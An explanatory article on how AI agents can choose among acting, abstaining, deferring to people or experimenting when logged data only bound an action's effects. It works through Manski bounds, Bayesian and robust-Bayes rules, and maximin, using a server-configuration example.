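# How AI Agents Should Decide When Data Only Bound an Action's Effects

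## Actions whose effects the data only bound

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as running commands, editing files or changing a machine's settings. To judge whether an action will help, an agent usually relies on records of what happened when people or other programs took that action before. These records may be too short, in which case longer ones will settle the question. In other cases, no amount of data of the same kind would be enough. The records then only narrow the action's effect to a range, which may run from harm to benefit.

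Econometricians have worked on this problem for decades. They call a quantity *point identified* when unlimited data of the available kind, combined with the analyst's assumptions, would reveal its exact value, and *partially identified* when they would only narrow it to a range or set. The values that fit both the data and the assumptions make up the *identified set*, and the ends of that set are its *bounds*.

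Decision theorists have not agreed on what an agent should do when the identified set includes both harm and benefit. The agent could put probabilities on the values in the set and choose the action with the best average result. It could choose the action whose worst result is least bad, or the one that could fall least far short of the best available action. It could also decline to choose on such evidence and instead leave things as they are, ask a person or run a trial.

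### Why longer logs do not settle the matter

Suppose an agent manages servers and can apply a configuration change to any of them. Engineers have already applied the change to 40% of an earlier batch, for reasons they did not log. Of the servers they changed, 90% ran without failure, compared with 70% of the 60% they left alone. The raw success rate was therefore 20 percentage points (+0.20) higher with the change. The agent must now decide whether to apply the change to a new batch with the same make-up, and it can see nothing that distinguishes one server from another.

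But the agent needs to compare the share of servers that would run without failure if all of them had the change with the share that would if none had it. The log can hold each server's outcome with the change or without it, never both. In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, the Northwestern economist Charles Manski (1999) treats this as a matter of logic, since the options exclude each other and nobody can observe both results for the same case. The logs of AI agents have the same gap. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Last Doubt* that these logs don't show whether another action would have done as well with fewer resources when a run succeeds, or which other action would have prevented the failure when a run fails.

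The gap would matter little if the engineers had picked servers at random, because the changed and unchanged servers would then both be fair samples of the whole batch. But the engineers had reasons for their choices, and those reasons may have been related to how likely a server was to fail. This problem is called *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both which action people take and the outcome.

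Two invented histories show how much the effect of the change could vary given this data. In one, the engineers changed the servers with the newest hardware. All of these would have run without failure if left alone, and the change broke one in ten. Changing the older servers would have cut the share that run from 70% to 50%. The share of working servers would then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 if the whole batch were changed and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 if it were all left alone, so the change lowers the share by 0.16.

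In the other history, the engineers changed the servers that had been giving trouble. Only 40% of those would have run without failure if left alone, so the change helped them a great deal. It would also have raised the share of healthier servers running without failure from 70% to 95%. Changing every server would keep 93% working and changing none would keep 58%, so the change raises the share of working servers by 35 percentage points. Both histories produce exactly the same log. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) provides test cases for agents based on this pattern, including service restarts, in which a hidden factor can give a harmful action better recorded outcomes than the alternative.

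Sampling error is a separate problem. In a log of 1,000 servers, 400 of them changed, the 90% figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. In a log of 100,000 servers, the standard error falls to about 0.15 points, but the two histories fit the longer log exactly as well as the shorter one. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that the economist Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949. Koopmans proposed imagining that we already know the full distribution of the observations, then asking what we still could not conclude. Whatever remains open is a problem of identification, and collecting more data of the same kind will not solve it.

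In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss a US poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If one assumes nothing about the people who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Calling ten times as many people would not narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. Dominitz and Manski conclude that only a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who did not respond can narrow it.

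### From the log to the bounds

Some conclusions about the servers need no assumption at all beyond the fact that a share lies between 0 and 1. The method is Manski's, from 1990, and it rests on the rule that the average of a whole is the weighted average of its parts. Call the share of servers that run without failure *welfare*, since it is what the agent's decision is meant to make large; if the agent asks an engineer for help, the cost of asking comes off it. The log leaves two numbers open:

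- u, the share of the servers left alone that would have run without failure with the change;
- v, the share of the changed servers that would have run without failure without it.

Welfare if all servers get the change is then

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × u = 0.36 + 0.6u,

and welfare if all are left alone is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × v = 0.42 + 0.4v.

The log doesn't restrict u or v, so each can be anything from 0 to 1. Welfare therefore lies in [0.36, 0.96] with the change and in [0.42, 0.82] without it. The effect of the change is the difference, −0.06 + 0.6u − 0.4v. It is lowest when u is 0 and v is 1, which gives 0.36 − 0.82 = −0.46, and highest when u is 1 and v is 0, which gives 0.96 − 0.42 = 0.54. Every value in [−0.46, 0.54], including the raw comparison's +0.20, fits the log equally well.

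The width of each welfare range equals the share of servers for which nobody saw the relevant outcome, which is 0.6 for the change and 0.4 for leaving things alone. With two options these shares always add up to 1, so the range for the effect always has width 1. Without the log, the effect could be anything from −1 to +1, so the log cuts the range in half. But any interval of width 1 between −1 and +1 includes zero. Manski calls the general result "simple but unpleasant". Even if every changed server had run and every other server had failed, the change might have done nothing, because the 40% of servers that the engineers changed might be exactly the ones that never fail.

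### What assumptions add

To narrow the bounds, the agent or the people who built it must assume something about the missing outcomes. One natural assumption is that the engineers chose, on average, the better option for each group. The changed servers, of which 90% ran, would then have done no better without the change, so v is at most 0.9. The servers left alone, of which 70% ran, would have done no better with it, so u is at most 0.7. The upper bound on welfare with the change falls from 0.96 to 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78, and the upper bound without it falls from 0.82 to 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78.

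The two figures agree because 78% of servers across the batch ran without failure when the engineers were deciding, and no blanket policy can beat that if they gave each group the option that suited it. The effect now lies in [−0.42, 0.36]. Assuming the engineers chose well lowers the best case for the change by 0.18 and raises the worst case by only 0.04. The assumption counts mainly against the change because it implies that the engineers were right to leave the larger group alone.

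Other assumptions move the bounds in other directions.

| Assumption | Welfare, all changed | Welfare, all left alone | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.42 to 0.82 | −0.46 to 0.54 |
| Engineers chose the better option on average in each group | 0.36 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.78 | −0.42 to 0.36 |
| The change never makes a server fail | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.54 |
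| Engineers changed the sturdier servers | 0.36 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.82 | −0.46 to 0.20 |
| Engineers changed the more fragile servers | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.42 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Engineers chose as if by lottery | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

"Sturdier" here means that, under either option, the changed servers would on average have done at least as well as the others, and "more fragile" means the reverse. The assumption that the change never makes a server fail is standard, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it monotonicity. It is also dangerous, because an agent that uses it to decide whether the change does harm has already assumed that it does none.

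A study of young offenders in Utah shows how much a conclusion can differ between two defensible assumptions. In *Bounding Disagreements about Treatment Effects*, Manski and Nagin (1998) asked whether residential treatment makes offenders more or less likely to offend again. Tabarrok's teaching notes, *Manski Bounds* (2008), give their figures for 13,197 juveniles. Judges had sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of that group offended again within two years, compared with 59% of the rest. With no assumptions, the treatment could lower reoffending by as much as 56 percentage points or raise it by as much as 44.

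Manski and Nagin then tried two assumptions about how judges decide. The first was that judges pick the sentence most likely to prevent a new offence. The second was that they send the highest-risk juveniles to residential treatment regardless of its effect. The study also assumed that the treatment works the same way in every court district, even though districts differ in how often they use it. This can narrow the bounds considerably, because the true effect must lie within every district's bounds. (In Manski's example, three doctors' patients have chances of survival in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it lies in [0.5, 0.6].) For juveniles with at least two earlier referrals, the same data now implied that residential treatment raises reoffending by 2 to 6 percentage points under the first assumption and lowers it by 11 to 62 points under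 the second. Tabarrok comments, convincingly, that the conclusions depend much more on the assumptions about how judges assigned treatment than on the data.

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less reason there is to believe it. The law is a caution and doesn't measure how credible an assumption is. The last row of the table gives a single number but requires the strongest assumptions, while the first row requires none and leaves the sign of the effect open. Manski advises starting from the first row and adding assumptions one at a time, so that everyone can see how each one changes the conclusion.

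Logging more about each server, such as its age and past faults, lets an agent compare similar servers, but it may not make the comparison fair. In a dispute that Dominitz and Manski describe, the statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the more background variables an investigator records, the safer it becomes to treat the remaining differences as chance. Manski replies that this may be true in a particular setting but has no general foundation, because a choice can be as good as random given a short list of variables and stop being so given a longer one. The dispute matters for an agent with very detailed logs, which could easily mistake detail for a solution. The engineers may have acted on a hunch or a conversation that the logs don't record. Analysts can also ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the decision, which is often easier to answer than whether such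 a factor exists.

### States, dominance and regret

The proposed rules for choosing under such conditions share a few terms. A *state* is one complete way the world could be that fits the data and the assumptions. For the servers, a state is a pair of values for u and v, and each of the two invented histories is one state. Dominitz and Manski treat the "identified set" of econometrics and the "set of states" of decision theory as the same thing. The agent knows this set but not which state in it is true.

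Each action c has a definite welfare w(c, s) in each state s. An action d *dominates* an action c if w(d, s) is at least as large as w(c, s) in every state and larger in at least one. Almost everyone agrees that an agent should never choose a dominated action, and this rules out some actions. For example, suppose an engineer would tell the agent to leave the servers alone whatever the facts were. Asking the engineer would then lower welfare without changing what happens to the servers, so leaving them alone without asking dominates asking.

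Neither changing all the servers nor leaving them all alone dominates the other, however. In the state where the engineers had picked the newest hardware, leaving the servers alone gives 0.82 and changing them gives 0.66. In the state where they had picked the troublesome servers, leaving them alone gives 0.58 and changing them gives 0.93. Assuming that the engineers chose well does not settle the choice, because the range that remains, [−0.42, 0.36], still includes zero. If an agent assumed instead that the engineers had chosen by lottery, only one state would remain, in which changing the servers is better by 0.20, and leaving them alone would be dominated. Dominitz and Manski warn against doing this because an agent that considers too few states discards actions that may well be the right ones.

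*Regret* measures how much an action costs the agent by being the wrong one. In a given state it is the welfare lost by not having taken the action that is best in that state:

regret of c in s = (largest welfare that any action reaches in s) − w(c, s).

If the agent can only change all the servers or leave them all alone, changing them has a regret of 0.82 − 0.66 = 0.16 in the newest-hardware state and none in the troublesome-servers state. Leaving them alone has no regret in the newest-hardware state and a regret of 0.93 − 0.58 = 0.35 in the troublesome-servers state. Regret here is only a numerical difference, not a feeling, and the agent may never learn how large it was because it depends on the outcome nobody sees.

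Researchers developed this way of using bounds to make decisions between 1990 and 2000. Bounds themselves are older. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces them to work on measurement error in the 1920s and 1930s, but they remained scattered results until Manski began a systematic programme with papers in 1989 and 1990. The 1990 paper contains the no-assumption bounds on a treatment's effect. For most of the decade the programme dealt with what can be known, before addressing decisions in papers such as *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (Manski, 2013), which first appeared in 1998 at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. It argues that a planner clearly should not choose dominated treatments, but that there is no clear answer about which treatment to choose. A paper of 2000 then formalised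 the connection between bounds and decisions. As *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) describes it, a failure of identification leaves the decision maker facing what Daniel Ellsberg had called ambiguity in 1961, which is uncertainty that a probability distribution may not be able to express.

### Acting, abstaining, deferring and experimenting

Manski's planner was typically a doctor or a public agency choosing between treatments. An AI agent considering a doubtful action has more options. It can *act*, which for the servers means applying the change, or *abstain*, which means leaving them as they are. It can *defer* the decision to someone else, usually a person who may know more. Or it can *experiment*, trying the change on randomly chosen servers to learn its effect before deciding about the rest.

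Research on language-model agents often merges some of these options. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they should hold back, counts refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action all as abstention. That is reasonable for testing mainly whether an agent went ahead when it should not have, but not for comparing decision rules, because the options lead to different results. Abstaining leads to whatever happens if the servers are left unchanged, while the result of deferring depends on what the engineer knows and is reduced by the cost of the engineer's time.

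The result of abstaining can be uncertain, although people tend to treat it as a safe, known baseline for measuring the risk of acting. In the server example, the result of abstaining could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82, because nobody saw how the servers that the engineers changed would have run without the change. If those were the troublesome ones, many of them would fail under a policy of leaving every server alone. In other cases the result of abstaining is known. If the new batch had consisted only of the kind of server that engineers had always left alone, the log would show that the result is 70%. An agent has to check its own log to find out which case applies.

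Deferring can bring in information that the log lacks. The engineers had reasons for their choices, and one of them may remember that the changed servers were the new ones, which would rule out a large part of the identified set. The value of deferring depends on what the person knows and how much time and effort it takes to ask.

An experiment removes the cause of the problem. If the agent picks at random which servers to change, nothing about a server can influence whether it gets the change. The changed and unchanged servers in the trial are then both fair samples of the batch. The effect becomes point-identified, and only sampling error remains, which a larger trial reduces.

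Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, apply this to the supervision of agents. They ask whether it helps to have a reviewer check a step that an agent proposes, for example before a customer-service agent cancels an order. Ordinary records of agents at work cannot by themselves identify the answer, so they randomise within each run. Each time the agent reaches a step that qualifies for review, they decide at random whether the review takes place, and the agent then carries on. They did not need to know how the agents worked internally. Because a review can change everything that comes after it, they define its effect as the difference it makes to the final outcome, given all that had happened up to that step. In a simulated shop, review improved the chance of success for several groups of order-handling steps. In another test environment, ToolSandbox, its effect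 varied with the agent and with the capability that the task required.

Software agents, unlike doctors, can sometimes try every action from the same starting point. Liu and colleagues saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, made a copy for each kind of action open to the agent, and let the agent play every copy through to the end. The actions were to ask the user, to search for information, to make a change that the agent could undo, and to make one that it could not. This yielded 3,115 outcomes, including those an ordinary log would lack because it records only the action taken. They ran each action only once from each point, so a recorded outcome may differ from the action's average outcome. The method also requires an environment that can be copied. A team can often copy a test system, but it usually cannot copy live servers with real users, so there the agent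 has only an ordinary log.

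## The Bayesian view: put probabilities on what the data leave open

An agent that can neither copy its servers nor run a trial has to decide from the log. The log leaves open u and v, the unseen success rates of the unchanged servers with the change and of the changed servers without it. A Bayesian agent puts a probability distribution, called a *prior*, on the possible values of u and v, and takes the action with the highest expected welfare. In symbols, it chooses the action c that maximises

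Σ π(s) w(c, s),

where π(s) is the probability it gives to state s and the sum runs over all states (an integral replaces the sum when the states form a continuous range).

For the servers the arithmetic is short. Welfare rises in a straight line with u and v, so only their averages under the prior, E[u] and E[v], affect the choice:

- applying the change gives 0.36 + 0.6 E[u];
- leaving the servers alone gives 0.42 + 0.4 E[v].

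Suppose the agent treats u and v as independent and every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each then has a mean of 0.5. The agent expects 0.66 from applying the change and 0.62 from leaving the servers alone, so it applies the change.

### The case for a prior

The most influential argument for this rule starts from preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms that he thought any reasonable person's preferences among actions should satisfy. One requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that the choice between two actions depend only on the states in which their results differ. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they had a single probability distribution over the states and maximised expected utility, where utility is a number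 for how much they value each result. Manski notes that the converse also holds, and that an agent that follows any other rule must break at least one axiom in some possible choice.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had earlier reached a similar conclusion by thinking about bets. Suppose an agent would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the change helps, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. Together the tickets always pay 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not the change helps. De Finetti showed that an agent avoids all sure losses only if its prices follow the rules of probability. But the argument depends on the agent being willing to buy and sell each ticket at the same price. An agent that buys the first ticket only below 0.40 and sells it only above 0.60 can avoid sure losses without having a single probability that the change helps.

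A single prior also keeps an agent consistent over time. The agent could plan what to do for every log it might find, or it could read the log first and then work out the best action. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) explains why the two methods agree for a Bayesian. The expected loss of a plan is the average, over all possible logs, of the expected loss after reading each one, so choosing the best action for each log also gives the best plan. An agent that plans a long task in advance therefore has no reason to abandon its plan halfway merely because the data have come in.

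The rule gives an answer except in a tie, and it can use knowledge that is too uncertain to serve as an assumption. For example, if the agent suspects that the engineers chose well, its prior might have averages of 0.4 for u and 0.5 for v. The agent then expects 0.60 from applying the change and 0.62 from leaving the servers alone, so it leaves them alone. If it is unsure whether to trust the engineers, it can give this prior a weight of q and the uniform prior a weight of 1 − q. Leaving the servers alone is worth 0.62 under both priors, while applying the change is worth 0.66 − 0.06q, so the agent applies the change if q is below two-thirds. With bounds, the agent would have to either assume that the engineers chose well or drop that assumption.

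A prior also lets the agent calculate how much information is worth. With the uniform prior, the agent expects welfare of 0.66 if it must choose now. If it could first learn u and v exactly, it would apply the change only when that was better, and it would expect about 0.73. Learning more about u and v is therefore worth up to about 0.07 in welfare, which the agent can compare with the cost of a trial or of an engineer's time.

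### What the log never revises

In most statistical problems, the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. Two agents that begin with different opinions about the success rate of the changed servers will come to agree if neither ruled out the true rate at the start. Under partial identification, this holds for only part of the problem.

Write φ for the identified quantities, which here are the share of servers that the engineers changed and the success rates in the two groups. Write θ for the pair (u, v). The probability of seeing any particular log depends on φ alone, so Bayes' rule gives

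p(φ, θ | log) ∝ p(log | φ) p(φ) p(θ | φ).

The first two factors on the right are proportional to p(φ | log), the agent's updated belief about φ. Dividing by it leaves

p(θ | φ, log) = p(θ | φ).

As the log grows, the agent becomes certain of φ, and its beliefs about u and v settle at p(θ | φ) for the true φ. The prior already contained that distribution. The agent may change its mind about u along the way, for instance if it expects u to be high when the observed success rates are high. But that expectation is also part of the prior, and the agent can't test it with any log of this kind.

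An agent with the uniform prior and an agent that trusts the engineers can read the same log of a million servers and disagree forever, with one applying the change and the other leaving the servers alone. An agent torn between the two priors can't use the log to decide between them either. Both priors assign the same probability to every possible log, so reading one doesn't change the weight q. Lim proves this in general for sets of priors that predict the same data, and treats it as the reason such an agent lacks quantifiable knowledge of which prior is more plausible.

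Adding a prior can make the reported uncertainty narrower than the bounds. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples, Bayesian credible sets containing the values with the highest posterior density leave out part of the estimated identified set, whereas conventional confidence sets extend beyond its ends. The bounds on the effect of the agent's change are −0.46 and 0.54, but with the uniform prior its 90% credible interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.39, so the prior alone removes nearly a third of the range.

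There is also no neutral prior. Uniform priors on u and v do not give a uniform prior on the effect, because many more combinations of u and v produce middling effects than extreme ones. Another agent might express its ignorance by treating each unseen outcome as the toss of a fair coin. Its averages for u and v are again 0.5, so it also applies the change. But in a log of 1,000 servers, the randomness in hundreds of independent tosses almost averages out, so this agent is about 99% sure that the change helps, while the agent with uniform priors puts the chance at 57%. The coin-tossing agent would therefore see almost no point in running a trial. Its confidence comes entirely from assuming that the unseen outcomes are independent, and hidden confounding is a strong reason to doubt that assumption.

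### Whether a credible prior exists

This is why Dominitz and Manski reject priors as a general solution. In 1977 Donald Rubin proposed that survey researchers put a subjective distribution on how people who do not respond differ from those who do. Dominitz and Manski object that there is usually "little credible basis to choose a prior" of this kind, and that researchers who choose one anyway claim more certainty than they have. They are also unpersuaded by attempts to derive a prior from a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, defined an agent's intelligence in 2007 as its average performance over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Dominitz and Manski reply that "simple" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely. The server example supports their reply. "The engineers changed the newest servers"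 and "the engineers changed the troublesome servers" are equally simple, but in the two invented histories the effect is −0.16 under the first and +0.35 under the second.

Savage's theorem does not determine which prior an agent should use. As Manski points out, its probabilities mathematically summarize a pattern of choices and need not have any connection with reality. An agent could satisfy every axiom with a prior that puts u at almost exactly 1, even if every engineer thought that absurd.

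Some critics reject the axioms too. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse, so no probabilities fit both. The pattern violates the sure-thing principle, because adding yellow to both bets should not change which is better. Bayesians regard it as a mistake that people should correct. Ellsberg thought it was reasonable because the share of red balls is known, while the share of black balls could be anything from 0 to two-thirds. That range is in effect an identified set.

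Bayesians reply that the other rules have the same problem, since they too choose an action that the data do not justify. An agent that leaves the servers alone acts like a Bayesian who believes that E[u] is below 0.1 + ⅔ E[v], and an agent that applies the change acts like one who believes it is above. Stating a prior at least makes the belief visible, so an engineer who knows better can dispute it. Dominitz and Manski would accept part of this argument, since they hold that no rule is uniquely best and that decision theory can offer only reasonable ones.

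The reply shows that no rule follows from the data alone, but it does not make an invented prior credible. An agent can behave like a Bayesian with a certain prior without having any grounds to believe that prior. The Bayesian rule is strongest when evidence supports the prior. If a company had run trials of fifty earlier changes and compared each with its log, it would know a lot about how its engineers choose, and an agent that ignored this would waste information. Without such a record, the agent should show how much the answer depends on the prior. Moon and Schorfheide recommend that researchers report the estimated identified set and the prior within it alongside any credible set. An agent could also report the point at which its choice would change. When E[v] is 0.5, that point is E[u] = 0.43, which lies between the two priors' values of E[u] in the example.

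### Averaging only over what the data can teach

One compromise is to use a prior only where data can correct it. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) develops such a rule. For each possible value of the identified quantities, the agent finds each action's largest regret over the identified set. It then averages these regrets over its posterior for the identified quantities and takes the action with the smallest average. The agent can also use loss instead of regret.

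Suppose the effect of an action lies between L and U. Leaving things alone can cost at most U, if U is positive, and acting can cost at most −L, if L is negative. The agent therefore acts if the average of

max(U, 0) + min(L, 0)

is at least zero. For the servers this is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, so the agent applies the change. The averaging has almost no effect here, because with a single log and no assumptions the 0.08 is a simple sum of shares that the agent observes, and errors in either direction cancel.

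Averaging matters more when several studies supply the bounds. Christensen and colleagues used 14 randomised trials of job-training programmes from different countries to decide whether to offer such a programme to young men in Germany. They assumed that the effect in Germany could differ from the effect in each trial by an amount that grows with the differences between the two populations. Each trial then implies a lower bound, and the highest of these is the worst case. The two highest were close, at −0.319 and −0.330, and the estimates had a typical standard error of 0.034. When Christensen and colleagues treated the estimates as exact, the best choice was not to offer the programme, but this reversed when they averaged over the sampling error. Since either trial might have the higher bound, the expected value of the higher one is above −0.319, which makes the worst case for the programme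 less bad. For young women, both methods favoured the programme.

Christensen and colleagues prove that in large samples treating estimates as exact can be strictly worse by their criterion, and that every smooth prior that excludes no value of the identified quantities leads to the same decisions. Their rule therefore removes the permanent disagreement between Bayesians, but it still requires assumptions about the bounds. In the job-training example, they had to allow the German effect to differ from the trials by ten times as much as an earlier study had allowed, because otherwise no effect would have fitted all 14 trials.

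### Sets of priors

The hybrid rule is a special case of *robust Bayesian* analysis, also called Gamma-minimax, in which the agent has a set of priors and judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. If the set contains one prior, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If it contains every distribution over the states, only the worst state matters, as in guardrails based on the worst plausible theory. The hybrid rule's set combines one prior on the identified quantities with every possible distribution inside the identified set.

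Between these extremes, an agent can trust a prior up to a point. In ε-contamination, it gives its favoured prior a weight of 1 − ε and lets the remaining ε go to any distribution. If the favoured prior is uniform, the lowest expected welfare is 0.66(1 − ε) + 0.36ε from applying the change and 0.62(1 − ε) + 0.42ε from leaving the servers alone. The agent applies the change if ε is below 0.4 and leaves the servers alone if it is above. The people in charge then have to judge how much they distrust their prior, which is easier than judging which prior is true.

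An agent with a set of priors can gain by choosing at random between two actions, but an agent with a single prior never does, because the expected welfare of a mixture then lies between those of the two actions. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy maker who has trial results from one population and must decide for another, where the effect may differ by up to k. Every prior in the set gives the true effect in the trial population two equally likely values, equal in size and opposite in sign, and the set allows any belief about the gap between the populations.

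In an example with k = 1, the trial effect is either +0.5 or −0.5. If it is +0.5, the effect in the new population lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that, after a positive estimate, the policy maker minimises the worst expected regret only by acting with probability 0.75. If the effect there is 1.5, failing to act a quarter of the time gives an expected regret of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. If it is −0.5, acting three-quarters of the time gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Acting for certain would raise the second figure to 0.5, and never acting would raise the first to 1.5. After a negative estimate, the probability of acting is 0.25.

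The result shows that randomising can be useful even in decisions made after the data arrive. But the rule awkwardly gives the same 0.75 whether the estimate is barely or far above zero, and its worst-case regret does not shrink to zero even when the true effect in the trial population is very large. This is partly due to the two-value prior, which Aradillas Fernández and colleagues chose to keep the mathematics manageable.

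An agent that uses a set of priors also loses consistency over time. In the same study, when randomising is allowed, the best plan made before seeing the evidence matches the best choice made after seeing it only if the sign of the effect is no longer in doubt. In Lim's example of how this conflict can arise, a policy's average effect in the target population is −t in a bad case and +t in an equally likely good case, where t could be anything from 1 to 3. Approving the policy whatever the evidence then has an expected effect of zero under every prior in the set.

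Now suppose the decision maker will receive a signal that is right 75% of the time. After a bad signal the expected effect is −0.5t, which is −1.5 in the worst case, t = 3. After a good signal it is +0.5t, which is +0.5 in the worst case, t = 1. These worst cases average −0.5, so approving now looks like a loss. The loss is imaginary because it depends on t being 3 after a bad signal and 1 after a good one, and no prior in the set allows both. It grows as the signal becomes more accurate.

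Lim proves that updating introduces no such foreign beliefs if and only if the set meets two conditions. The agent must keep one distribution for the identified quantities, and for each value of those quantities, its set of beliefs about the rest must not depend on its beliefs at other values. Lim argues that an agent should update first and then guard against the worst case only if its set meets both conditions. More informative data are then never worth less to the agent than less informative data, as with a single prior. For the servers, this means keeping one distribution for the success rates in the log and letting only the beliefs about u and v vary.

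## The maximin view: choose the best guaranteed result

An agent that distrusts every prior can do without one and compare only the worst results. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this idea, which he set out in a book in 1950. The agent finds the lowest welfare that each action could give in any state and takes the action for which this figure is highest. In symbols, it chooses the action c that maximises

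min w(c, s),

where the minimum runs over all states s. Wald wrote of minimising the largest loss, which comes to the same thing when loss is welfare with the sign reversed.

For the servers, the lowest welfare is 0.36 with the change and 0.42 without it, so the maximin agent doesn't apply the change. Changing only some of the servers doesn't help, because if the agent changes a randomly chosen share a of them, the lowest welfare is 0.36a + 0.42(1 − a), which is highest when a is 0. The Bayesian agent with the uniform prior applied the change after reading the same log.

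Both worst cases occur in the same state, where u and v are 0 and every outcome that nobody saw would have been a failure. The worst-case figures are then just the successes the engineers recorded, which are 36% of the batch with the change and 42% without it. The choice therefore depends on how often the engineers used each option as well as on how well it worked. Had they changed 60% of the batch with the same success rates, the two figures would have been 0.54 and 0.28, and the agent would have applied the change. At those success rates, the choice switches when the engineers change about 44% of the batch. Caution about an option that few people have tried is reasonable, but the maximin rule produces it by treating every untried case as a failure.

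### What the guarantee covers

The rule appeals to people who work on safety because it guarantees a minimum result. Sampling error aside, at least 42% of the new batch will run if the agent leaves it alone, whatever reasons the engineers had for their choices. Nobody has to defend a probability to reach this figure. But the guarantee does not limit how much the agent may lose by passing up the other action. If the engineers had picked the troublesome servers, the share of the batch that runs would be 35 percentage points lower with the batch left alone than with the other action.

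Wald thought his rule "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. He did not derive it from preferences the way Savage derived expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave an argument of that kind in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They start from another of Ellsberg's experiments, with two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in either urn but would rather bet on the first urn than the second, and no single probability distribution fits these preferences.

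Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about the second urn to form a single prior, so they consider several and value each bet by its lowest expected utility across those priors. If someone thinks the second urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, for example, a bet on either colour is worth only 40% of the prize, compared with 50% for the first urn.

Several of their axioms are standard, such as the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Two others matter more here:

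- *Certainty independence.* If an agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a lottery between f and a sure result to the same lottery between g and that sure result. The classical axiom requires this for uncertain results as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler drop that part because an uncertain result may offset the risk in f but not the risk in g.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* An agent that is indifferent between f and g finds a mixture of the two at least as good as either. Half a bet on red and half a bet on black from the second urn, for instance, pays half the prize for certain.

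They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if it ranks its options by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of priors. Unless the agent is indifferent between all its options, its preferences determine that set uniquely.

The theorem shows that worst-case reasoning can be coherent, but it doesn't determine how pessimistic an agent should be. The set of priors may contain a single prior, as for an ordinary Bayesian, or every distribution over the states, as under Wald's rule. Like Savage's prior, the set need not match what the data leave open. An agent that uses the whole identified set needs a separate reason for doing so, such as having no credible way to narrow it.

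### When the rule ignores the data

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) study a policy maker who sees some estimates and then chooses between a new policy and the status quo. The estimates have normally distributed errors and may not settle which option is better, even in large samples. One of their theorems shows that the policy maker can do no better by the maximin rule than to keep the status quo whatever the estimates are. It requires two conditions:

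- in at least one state, the new policy is no better than the status quo;
- the lowest welfare that the status quo gives in those states is also the lowest that it gives in any state.

To prove this, let W be welfare under the status quo in a given state, U the effect of the new policy on welfare, and p the probability that any given plan for responding to the estimates leads to the policy's adoption. Expected welfare is then W + pU. Where U is zero or negative, this cannot exceed W, so no plan can guarantee more than the lowest W among those states. By the second condition, that is also the lowest W among all states, which the policy maker can guarantee by never adopting the policy.

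The second condition holds automatically if welfare under the status quo is known. In the main example of Montiel Olea and colleagues, a country considers a policy that other countries have tried. The more two countries differ, the more the policy's effect may differ between them. If welfare under the status quo is set to zero, the best guarantee is also zero, and the policy maker secures it by never adopting the policy.

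This holds even if every other country reports a large gain. The policy maker judges a plan before the estimates arrive, and the possible states include some in which the policy does harm everywhere. Sampling error could produce large positive estimates even in those states, so any plan that sometimes leads to adoption has a negative expected result in the worst case. Montiel Olea and colleagues call the criterion "ultra-pessimistic" and trace this criticism to Savage in 1951.

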